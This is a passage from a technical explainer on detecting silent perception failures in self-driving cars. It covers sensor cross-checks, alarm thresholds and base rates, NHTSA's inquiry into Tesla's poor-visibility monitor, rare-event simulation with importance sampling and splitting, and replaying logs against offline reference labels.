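Apollo's perception system produced four obstacle lists, one each from the camera, lidar and radar, and one that fused them. The researchers compared every pair of lists for missing or extra obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart, and mismatched obstacle types. They ran the resulting 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. If the camera's list differs from both the lidar and radar lists, and those two match, the camera's list is probably wrong.

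Real tests make mistakes, so one version of the method assigns probabilities to them. For each possible failure i, let dᵢ be the probability that the test detects it and aᵢ the probability of a false alarm when it is absent. Then

P(test passes) = product of (1 − dᵢ) for failures present × product of (1 − aᵢ) for failures absent

Suppose that d is 0.9 and a is 0.02 for both the camera and the lidar. Their comparison passes 96% of the time if both are right, about 10% if one is wrong, and 1% if both are wrong. The 1% figure is far too low if both miss the same pedestrian, because their lists then agree and the comparison passes.

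Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous failures the 18 tests could always identify. The number is five if every test is perfect, and three if a test can be wrong only when everything it checks has failed. It is zero if a test may overlook any failure, and the researchers describe such tests as the easiest to build.

The probabilistic method judged whether each of 16 possible failures was present at each moment. It was right 93.3% of the time, so it made about one error each time it ran. Accuracy can make a monitor look better than it is, because most possible failures are absent at any moment and a monitor that never reports anything is usually right. In the same evaluation, the method's precision was 85% and its recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the failures.

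Deciding whether anything has failed is the easier task. On this task, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the simulated car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped until the deer was back in the radar's view. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average. The monitor raised no false alarms in those runs, but all ten included a deer.

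Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a simpler version, called a function monitor, in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. It calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, and checks whether the camera and lidar object lists agree on the type, size and distance of everything inside. It ignores objects outside the zone to avoid alarms about those that pose no immediate danger. If the lists disagree, the car is meant to switch to a more cautious mode, but the researchers left that part for later work.

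The monitor was tested on a stationary model car, one-eighth of full size, in three scenes. It raised no alarm for a wooden dummy outside the zone, raised one when only the lidar detected a dummy inside it, and raised none when both sensors detected a traffic light. This shows that the logic works, but three scenes are too few to estimate how often it fails. The monitor treats two empty detection lists as agreement, so it raises no alarm when both sensors miss a pedestrian. The two sensors are also less independent than they look, because both feed the same type of neural network and the distances come from the lidar.

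### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine a single network. The simplest method uses the network's confidence score, and a more careful one runs several networks and measures how much their answers vary. Both assume that a network is less certain when it is wrong, but Kang and colleagues found exceptions in which the network was confident and wrong.

Another approach checks whether the input resembles the training data. One way to do this is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary street images. It reconstructs familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike the data the detector was trained on. Aslam and colleagues plan to combine their function monitor with a "situation monitor" of this general kind. Such a monitor might flag an overturned truck, but it would also flag a harmless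 carnival float, and a woman in a dark coat on an ordinary street might not look unusual enough to flag.

Such scores matter most when one network turns camera images directly into movements, as in some robots and experimental cars. These systems may have no object list to cross-check, so a failure detector instead scores, for example, how unusual the network's internal signals are.

Developers can set the alarm threshold for such a score with a method called conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs:

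1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This guarantee holds for any score, however the network works, but it covers only false alarms. A useless score, such as a random number, would also satisfy it and would catch about 5% of failures.

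### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 frames, and perception fails in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good frames leaves 5 failures silent. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

This is the base-rate problem. If π is the share of frames with a failure, c the coverage, and a the share of good frames that the monitor wrongly flags, then

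precision = cπ / (cπ + a(1 − π))

When failures are rare, most alarms are false unless the false-alarm rate a is about as small as the failure rate π. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good frame in 10,500.

At ten frames a second, the million frames last about 28 hours, and the false alarms arrive every ten seconds on average. No passenger would accept a car that braked that often. The engineers can raise the threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures, as in these invented figures:

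| Threshold | Coverage | Good frames flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 5 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 30 |

The choice of threshold depends on what the alarm does. If it makes the car brake hard, the high threshold may be the only tolerable one, even though it leaves six times as many silent failures as the medium one. If it only marks recordings for later review, the medium threshold is very useful, because reviewers would find a failure in about one of every 106 flagged frames, compared with one in 10,000 frames drawn at random.

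Engineers can also require an alarm to last for several frames before the car reacts. This removes brief glitches, but a false alarm with a lasting cause, such as a reflection in a shop window, will still get through. The wait also delays the reaction to real hazards. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in the half-second that five frames take. Uber made the same compromise with a one-second pause, which delayed its car's response in the fatal Tempe crash.

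The base rate also explains why a monitor's precision in a paper may not hold on the road. If half the test frames contain a failure, the medium-threshold monitor has a precision of 99%. Antonante and colleagues designed their scenarios to make Apollo fail, and Kang and colleagues applied a detector trained on still images to night-time video. Both are sensible ways to collect enough failures for an experiment, but they produce many more failures per frame than a mature system would in ordinary driving.

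### Coverage on failures that nobody has collected

Coverage doesn't depend directly on how common failures are, so it should carry over better from tests to the road. But measuring it requires a set of known failures. Hu created them by blanking data inside the network, repeating old frames, slowing the software down, and running a detector on images from a different source than its training data. Antonante and colleagues staged scenes such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck.

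Even a good test set leaves some statistical uncertainty about a monitor's coverage. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 test failures, the 95% interval for its coverage is about 89% to 98%. The interval for the share of failures it misses is then about 2% to 11%, a more than fivefold range.

Antonante and colleagues derived a formal bound on the average number of wrong judgements that their method will make in future:

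future average ≤ measured average + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

N is the number of possible failures, n is the number of labelled test moments, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With 16 possible failures and 95% confidence, shrinking the last term to 0.01 errors per moment would take about 4.7 million independent test moments. A monitor for failures that occur once in 10,000 frames would need a much tighter bound.

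The bound also assumes that future driving resembles the test data, which is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the kinds of failure its engineers know about, and these make up 80% of failures on the road. If it catches only 40% of the rest, its overall coverage is 84%, and the silent rate is more than three times what the engineers expect. They can't correct for this using the test set, because it contains none of the unknown kinds. The unknown kinds are also unlikely to be a random selection, because engineers write rules against errors they have noticed, and the remaining errors tend to be those that break no rule.

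### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

The best-documented dispute over such a monitor in customers' cars concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

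On 28 November 2023 a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in poor visibility, including that one.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. That day it published two notices titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one closing the first stage and the other opening the new one. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

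In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the alert came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An obscured camera can make the detector miss the vehicle, and a monitor that uses the same images may also fail to detect the obstruction.

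Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The update would not necessarily have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds in time. The analysis also doesn't estimate the monitor's coverage. If the monitor warns a driver who then takes over safely, NHTSA has no crash to review, so the nine cases overrepresent the monitor's failures. But they also leave out every occasion when the monitor missed the glare and the road happened to be clear.

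The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for the figures needed to evaluate a monitor: the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, missed failures and correct silences for two versions of it, along with their thresholds. It also asked which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, how long it takes to warn the driver, and how many miles Tesla's cars have driven with FSD each month. Finally, it asked what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any change in the number of missed failures.

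In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking at the road may not notice it. Drivers could therefore miss more warnings even if the monitor's measured coverage stayed the same.

Tesla maintains that cameras are sufficient. In April 2025 it said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* recounts that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and defended the removal of radar by saying it had added more noise than information. Musk's argument about radar is not unreasonable, because a second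 sensor that often reports objects that aren't there also produces false disagreements. However, fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so removing it also removed a possible check on the cameras in the conditions under investigation. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

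Tesla also points to its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports the company's figures of one collision with an airbag deployment per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on, and one per 2.1 million miles in Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features. Even if the comparison is fair, the FSD figure covers all weather and is lower because attentive drivers prevented some crashes, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor fails in fog.

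Tesla's answers to 24 questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the radar document, the strategy for keeping drivers ready to intervene, and the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

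## From 2018: simulating rare failures and weighting them back to a rate

When a fleet seldom fails, engineers have few failures to study when testing a detector, planner or monitor. In closed-loop simulation, they can cause failures deliberately. They also have the ground truth, so a short program can detect when perception software misses a simulated pedestrian, even if no alarm sounded and the car passed her safely.

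Such failures are hard to convert into a rate. Engineers who stage a hundred dangerous crossings learn how the car handles them, but not how often it would fail in a year of ordinary driving.

### A hundred million runs

The simplest approach is to draw scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real traffic, and count the failures. Suppose the car fails with probability r in each scenario and the engineers run N of them. They should see about N × r failures. For rare, independent events, the count typically varies by the square root of its expected value, so

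relative error ≈ √(Nr) / (Nr) = 1/√(Nr)

The error depends on how many failures the engineers see, and they need to see 100 for an error of 10%. If r is one in a million, that requires 100 million runs. At 10 seconds each, the runs add up to about 32 years of driving. A thousand computers simulating in real time would finish in 12 days, but the engineers would have to start again after the next software update.

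### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The engineers draw scenarios from a distribution q in which failures are common, then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The failure probability r is the sum of p(x) over all scenarios in which the car fails. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

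r = sum of p(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)]

The last expression is the average of p/q over runs drawn from q, counting each run that doesn't fail as zero. The engineers therefore weight each failure by p/q, add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

In an invented example, low sun dazzles the camera in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Independently, the pedestrian steps out from between parked vans in 1 of every 100. Both happen in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those and in no others. The true failure rate, which the engineers don't know, is therefore 1 in every 1,000,000 encounters.

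They run 4,000 simulations, with glare in half and a pedestrian stepping out in half. The two occur together in about 1,000 runs, and the car fails in about 100.

weight of each failure = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.00004

estimated rate = 100 × 0.00004 / 4,000 = 1 in a million

All the failures have the same weight, so the relative error is again about 10%, from 4,000 runs instead of 100 million.

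The method can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose the car also hits 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who step out without glare. Stepping out without glare is about 1,000 times as common as stepping out with it, so these cases double the true rate to two in a million. Only about 1,000 of the 4,000 runs test this situation, and there is a 90% chance that the car fails in none of them. The engineers would then report half the true rate, with a calculated error of 10%. If the car does fail in one such run, that failure has a weight of about 0.04, and the estimate jumps to 11 in a million. Engineers usually do the calculation only once, so it doesn't help them that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions.

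### Learning where the danger lies

The engineers in the example knew that glare and parked vans were dangerous. In a realistic simulation with hundreds of variables, they have to find a good q by searching. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, start from the ideal: a q that contains only failures, in their natural proportions. Every run would fail and every weight would equal r, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires knowing r in advance, so they approximate it with a procedure called the cross-entropy method:

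1. Simulate a few thousand scenarios and score each by its smallest time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if they kept moving as they were.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1%.
3. Shift q so that it produces scenarios like those more often.
4. Repeat many times, then draw a final sample from q and weight the failures by p/q.

They tried it on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test and five others driven by a neural network trained on videos of real traffic. The search could change where the vehicles started, how fast they were going, and 404 numbers inside the network that affect how it drives. The search learned to box in the car under test and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%.

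In 1.3 million random simulations of a lidar-based driving program, the estimated chance of coming within 0.14 seconds of a collision was 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, the weighted method gave 19.8 ± 8.9 per million and random simulation gave 20 ± 14.1. The gain in precision is modest and doesn't account for the 500,000 runs used to find q. With those extra runs, random simulation would have had a standard error of about 4.5 and been the better choice. The weighted method did better on a program that drove mainly by camera. Finding q took only 20,000 runs, and sampling from it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous scenarios as random sampling.

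### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids having to describe q with a formula. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 1 in 10 scenarios is slightly dangerous, 1 in 10 of those is more dangerous, and so on, then six such steps multiply to one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Draw scenarios from p, run them and rank them by danger.
2. Discard the safest, for example the safest 90%, and record what share remains.
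3. Replace the discarded scenarios with altered copies of the survivors. Accept an alteration only by a rule that keeps the scenarios in the proportions p would give them, among those at least as dangerous as the current threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches an actual failure, then multiply the recorded shares.

With n scenarios per step, an estimated share of one in ten has a relative variance of 9/n, so six steps together have a relative variance of 54/n. An error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 5,400 scenarios per step, or about 30,000 runs in all. This assumes the altered copies are as good as fresh draws. In practice they resemble the scenarios they came from, and the method may never find a kind of failure that none of the early scenarios came near.

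Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, which was then used in more than 4,500 vehicles. They ran its software in a simulator, on a kilometre of highway with five other vehicles, and varied the traffic, rain, cloud and height of the sun. They counted a failure whenever the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

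OpenPilot failed in about 1 of every 10,000 runs of about 200 metres each, or once per 1,250 miles. Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with random simulation. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures and used it as q, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold. Unlike the 2018 comparison, theirs gave random simulation extra runs to match the computation used by the search. They checked the estimate against 160,000 random runs, which would contain only about 16 failures, so the check itself has an error of roughly 25%.

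The failures fell into four groups, by sun or rain and by whether the vehicles were moving at similar or very different speeds. In one of the sunny failures, OpenPilot at first located the car ahead accurately. Then the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported that the car's position was very uncertain. The planning software made little use of that uncertainty. It relied on the best estimate of the position, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car. Engineers would have missed the error if they had tested the two components separately, because perception reported its uncertainty correctly and planning chose a safe path for the position it received.

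### Ordinary traffic with a few dangerous moments

Importance sampling becomes less efficient as the number of altered variables grows, because each one multiplies the weight by its own p/q, so the weights vary widely. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering few variables. Their simulated traffic behaves normally until a crash becomes possible. The software then scores each manoeuvre by multiplying how often real drivers make it by the chance that it would cause a crash, and makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to choose a high-scoring one. Only about 1.6% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres came from the altered distribution.

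The chance of a crash comes from a rough model of the car under test, which may be wrong. As a safeguard, the threatening vehicle still follows its natural behaviour some of the time. Every manoeuvre that is possible under p therefore remains possible under q, which is the condition for the weighted estimate to be correct on average. A poor model of the car makes the test slower but does not bias the estimate.

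In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding traffic should turn dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). In their basic highway test, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times as often as in natural simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates matched. They also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The table gives the number of runs needed for an interval of about ±30%.

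| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway, driver built from standard formulas | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| 2021, highway, driver trained by trial and error | 141 million | 23,200 |
| 2023, highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

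These savings are far larger than those O'Kelly and colleagues achieved. In simulation, the researchers checked the basic highway result directly by running more than 200 million tests in natural traffic. Nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track, so the result from 156 track tests depends entirely on the weights being right. This matters because one way of training the network in 2023 produced more and more crashes as training went on, yet its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

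Neither study tested perception in bad weather, so their rates mainly concern planning and would not include cases where the camera software missed a pedestrian in fog.

### Searches that find failures but give no rate

Many testing tools, including adaptive stress testing, one of the best known, look for failures without keeping track of p/q. Adaptive stress testing trains a program by trial and error to disturb the system until it crashes, with a higher reward for more probable disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the program adds errors to the other vehicle's position as the planner receives it.

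They compared this with random errors and with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the 30% of error sequences that had brought the vehicles closest together.

| Source of position errors | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

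By the rule of three, the random runs show only that the planner's collision rate in this scenario is below about 1 in 670. The other two percentages measure how well the search worked. Adaptive stress testing found collisions for about two cents of computing each, but they were nearly all alike and involved errors much less probable than those in the diffusion model's collisions. To estimate a rate, the researchers would have had to weight each collision by the ratio of its probability under natural errors to its probability under the search.

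A search for failures can also start from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that scans a simulation that ended safely for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It then reruns a short stretch around each moment with a small change, such as a faster model of car or a different steering angle. Across 34,416 simulations containing more than 600 failures, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random.

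Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, similarly searched the planning software of Baidu's Apollo for hazardous behaviours. They found 520 in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes. After they patched four of the causes, the behaviours linked to those four disappeared. These findings are useful for repairing Apollo, but the ratio of 520 to 20,635 reflects how the tool chose its tests, and a better search would have found a higher proportion of hazardous behaviours in the same software.

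### What goes into the rate besides the software

A weighted rate depends on p, which is a model of traffic and weather. In the example with the vans, suppose glare really occurs in 1 of every 250 encounters, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that p assumes. The 4,000 simulations and their 100 failures would be the same, but each failure should have four times the weight. The true rate would be four in a million, but the engineers would report one in a million. Running 400,000 simulations would reduce the statistical error from 10% to 1%, but the estimate would still be four times too low.

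The assumption that glare and stepping out are independent matters just as much. If people are three times as likely to step out at sunset, when they are walking home, the true rate is three times the estimate.

The OpenPilot result shows how much such choices can matter. Under the weather formulas that Norden and colleagues used, rain falls in about 42% of the runs. If it rained 6% of the time, rain would contribute a seventh as much to the failure rate. Every run has the sun up, so the estimate includes no failures at night. The simulator also had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened on the road.

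Simulations that give a planner imperfect positions also need a model of perception errors. Warner and colleagues assumed bell-shaped errors that grow with distance, with a standard deviation of about 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They chose this as an upper limit that a sensor should meet, without measuring a real sensor. Their model also treats the error at each moment as independent of the others. Under that assumption, the chance that 20 errors in a row are all more than one standard deviation to the left is 0.159²⁰, or about one in 10 quadrillion. If all 20 share the same error, for example because a camera is misaligned, the chance is 16%. The model also can't represent a missed vehicle, because it only changes the other vehicle's position and never removes the vehicle.

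The estimated rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. In the lidar test by O'Kelly and colleagues, raising the time-to-collision threshold from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds increased the estimate from 12.4 to 1,860 per million, a factor of 150. They measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so the lowest values came mostly from sideswipes.

Even if only collisions count as failures, some are the other driver's fault. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) count a collision as a valid failure only if the other vehicle left the car enough room to react. They assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres. For two vehicles travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake equally hard, the required distance is 30 × 0.2 + 5 = 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 35 metres. If a vehicle cut in 20 metres ahead and the car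 hit it, the crash would therefore count against the software with the 0.2-second reaction time but not with the one-second time.

### Does the rate describe the road or the simulator?

Weighted simulation appeals to developers because it can estimate a failure rate for each version of the software within days, whereas road miles build up too slowly for that. It can also count silent failures that no driver or monitor would notice.

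The method also has some uses that don't require an accurate traffic model. If the old software hits 10% of the pedestrians who step out in glare and the new software hits 5%, the new software halves the collision rate in that situation, however common glare is. But if the new software is also worse in rain, the overall comparison depends on p again. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the search still finds dangerous scenarios when p is inaccurate, although the resulting rate is then biased.

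Engineers can also correct p later by recalculating the weights, without repeating the simulations, as in the case where glare turned out to be four times as common. They can measure the individual conditions behind a failure on real roads much more easily than the failure itself. Estimating the frequency of glare to within 10% takes about 100,000 logged encounters if it occurs in 1 of 1,000, whereas measuring the failure directly would take 100 million. But checking how often glare and stepping out coincide takes about 10 million, and a combination of four or five conditions may be too rare to measure from any fleet's logs. The engineers then have to assume independence, with the same risk as when they assume that two sensors' errors are independent.

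These methods measure failure rates in the simulator, which may differ from rates on the road. Feng and colleagues say explicitly that "unbiased" means agreement with their simulated natural traffic. Their matching crash rates are therefore good evidence that the weights work, but showing that the simulation matches the road takes separate evidence. They built the simulated traffic in their 2021 paper from recordings of highway driving in daylight on dry roads, so a weighted rate from it can't describe driving on a wet night. O'Kelly and colleagues note that such recordings also show only how people drive around each other, not how they drive around an automated car.

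Norden and colleagues also concede that no search method, including their own, can make up for unrealistic images or people. A scenario that the simulator cannot produce never appears in the sample, so reweighting cannot account for it. Suppose the simulated pedestrians all wear bright clothes, and the car fails once in a million encounters with them. If dark coats at dusk cause another three failures per million encounters on real streets, the true rate is four per million. More simulation runs would only give a more precise estimate of the one-per-million rate.

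## From 2019: replaying logs against labels made in hindsight

Engineers can replay a recorded drive through perception software and check the resulting object list against a better description of the same street. The recordings contain real coats, fog and glare, which a simulator can only imitate. In 2019, Waymo, the ride-hailing company Lyft and others published recordings in which people had drawn boxes around the road users, so outside researchers could make this comparison too. Software can now draw many of these boxes because it runs after the drive and can use later parts of the recording.

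### From a log to a count of misses

The comparison has six steps:

1. Choose the logs, ideally at random from everything the fleet has driven.
2. Rerun the car's perception software on the recorded sensor data and save its object lists.
3. Build a reference, which is a second object list for the same moments, from human labels, an offline program or a better sensor.
4. Match the two lists, usually pairing each reported object with at most one object in the reference.
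5. Count the reference objects without a partner (misses) and the reported objects without a partner (false objects), and measure the position error of each pair.
6. Break the results down by distance, type of object and weather.

The last step is necessary because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested five image detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation. Their performance fell most in poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, and also fell with distance.

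Engineers can measure misses as a share of the objects in the reference. False objects have no such natural denominator, because an object list has no entries for empty space, so engineers can count them per hour or per kilometre instead.

### A rerun can differ from the drive

If the car saved its object lists, engineers can use them and skip the second step. They need to rerun the software if the lists are missing or if they want to test a newer version. But rerunning the same software on the same sensor data may not reproduce what the car computed, because the software's modules run in parallel and their timing varies.

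*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example for ROS 2, which many robots use to pass messages between modules. A planner starts every 20 milliseconds and uses the newest object list available. In one run, the list it uses at 40 milliseconds comes from the third camera image. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses the list from the second image. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes a similar effect in a 24-module test system based on the self-driving software Autoware. Lidar data wait at the planner until its timer fires, every 100 milliseconds. Depending on how the timers line up, the wait can be almost nothing or almost the full 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds.

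In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) replayed one recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors, using a program that works out a car's position from lidar scans. One processor gave the same result every time. On two others the position error varied substantially between runs, and on the weakest the program lost track of the car's position because it could not keep up. The researchers then built a replay tool that lets each step finish before advancing the clock. With this tool, every run on every processor gave an identical result.

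Such a replay is repeatable, but its results may differ from what happened on the road. If an overloaded computer in the car skipped the only two scans in which a pedestrian was visible, a replay that waits for every step to finish will detect her, and the silent failure will not be counted. The tool can add artificial delays, which would help if the car had logged the real ones. Engineers can also rerun some drives for which they still have the original object lists and check how often the new lists differ.

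### What an offline labeller knows

Suppose the woman in the dark coat is still half hidden by the van, and only a few laser pulses return from her. A second later she is in the open, and many more return. The car has to decide before it has those later scans. An offline program can find her in them, trace her path backwards and add her to the reference labels for the moment when she was barely visible. It can also use larger neural networks because it doesn't have to run in real time.

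Waymo's researchers built such a labeller for lidar data. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe how it works:

1. A detector processes five scans at a time. It repeats this for ten rotations of the scene and merges the results.
2. A tracker links the detections of each object through the whole recording.
3. The software gathers all the laser returns from each object and decides whether the object ever moved.
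4. For a parked car, it merges the returns from all moments into one dense shape and fits a single box. For a moving object, it fits a box at each moment, using the scans just before and after and the object's path.

A 20-second recording took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, or 45 times as long as the drive itself.

To see how much the future scans contributed, the researchers trained a version that could use only past scans. For parked vehicles, the share of boxes that overlapped the reference by at least 70% fell from 82.3% to 77.6%. For moving vehicles, it fell only from 85.7% to 84.3%. Parked cars probably gain more because the recording car drives past them and scans them from several sides. The test covers only the accuracy of boxes around objects the detector had already found, so it doesn't measure how many more objects can be found in hindsight.

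Waymo also compared the labeller with people. Three experienced human labellers independently relabelled each of five recordings, totalling 100 seconds of driving. The researchers then scored both the people and the labeller against the labels Waymo had already published. They used average precision, which accounts for both missed and false objects and has a perfect score of 100. *DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later tested its own labeller on the same recordings.

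| Average precision for vehicles | Boxes must overlap by 70% | Boxes must overlap by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.5 | 60.5 |
| Waymo's labeller (2021) | 85.4 | 56.9 |
| DetZero (2023) | 90.2 | 67.6 |

DetZero was the first offline labeller to beat the average person in this test, but the test covered only vehicles. People also made the published labels, so the score measures agreement with earlier labellers. According to Ma and colleagues, the people in the study labelled from single scans, whereas the published labels drew on several, so the software had information that the people lacked.

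Ma and colleagues found that DetZero produced fewer pedestrian labels than people did and left out some distant pedestrians. In a larger test, DetZero followed only 52% of pedestrians with a single track that matched at least 80% of their boxes. This is a serious weakness in a reference for silent failures, because the comparison can't count a missed pedestrian who isn't in the reference.

Waymo's labeller is also less accurate at longer distances. On recordings from Kirkland, Washington, mostly in rain, its score for vehicles fell from 91.9 within 30 metres to 52.5 beyond 50 metres. The score for a fast detector of the kind that runs in a car fell from 74.0 to 14.9. The labeller is much better than the detector at long range, but comparing the two would still undercount the detector's misses there.

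*Drones as Annotators* (2026) produces reference labels by combining lidar recordings from the ground with the view from a drone, which might see a person between two parked vans whom no sensor on the car could detect. Adding the drone's information to an existing automatic labeller raised its average precision from 29.8 to 83.0 when the researchers compared boxes from above, and from 13.0 to 49.0 when they included height. They also checked labels against a vehicle whose size and position they knew precisely. Somebody has to fly the drone, so the method suits selected streets better than a fleet's ordinary driving.

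### One scene, two counts

Even with a perfect reference, the number of misses depends on the rules for matching. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for testing perception on real roads. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that a tester has to make and should disclose.

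The most familiar choice is how closely two boxes must agree. A common measure is intersection over union, the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Small errors in size lower it sharply. For a car 4.8 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, a box with the same centre that is 8% too large in each dimension is only 38 centimetres too long, but the overlap is 1/1.08³, or 79%. The box passes at a threshold of 70% and fails at 80%. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% in Waymo's study lowered the human labellers' score from 86.5 to 60.5. Their boxes overlapped the published ones by 81% on average, and by 73% beyond 50 metres.

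The following invented scene has four road users, and the software reports two objects. The strict rule compares the boxes from above, requires an overlap of 50%, and counts everyone within 60 metres. The lenient rule requires only that the near sides of the boxes be within 1 metre of each other. It excludes anyone hidden from the car or more than 40 metres away.

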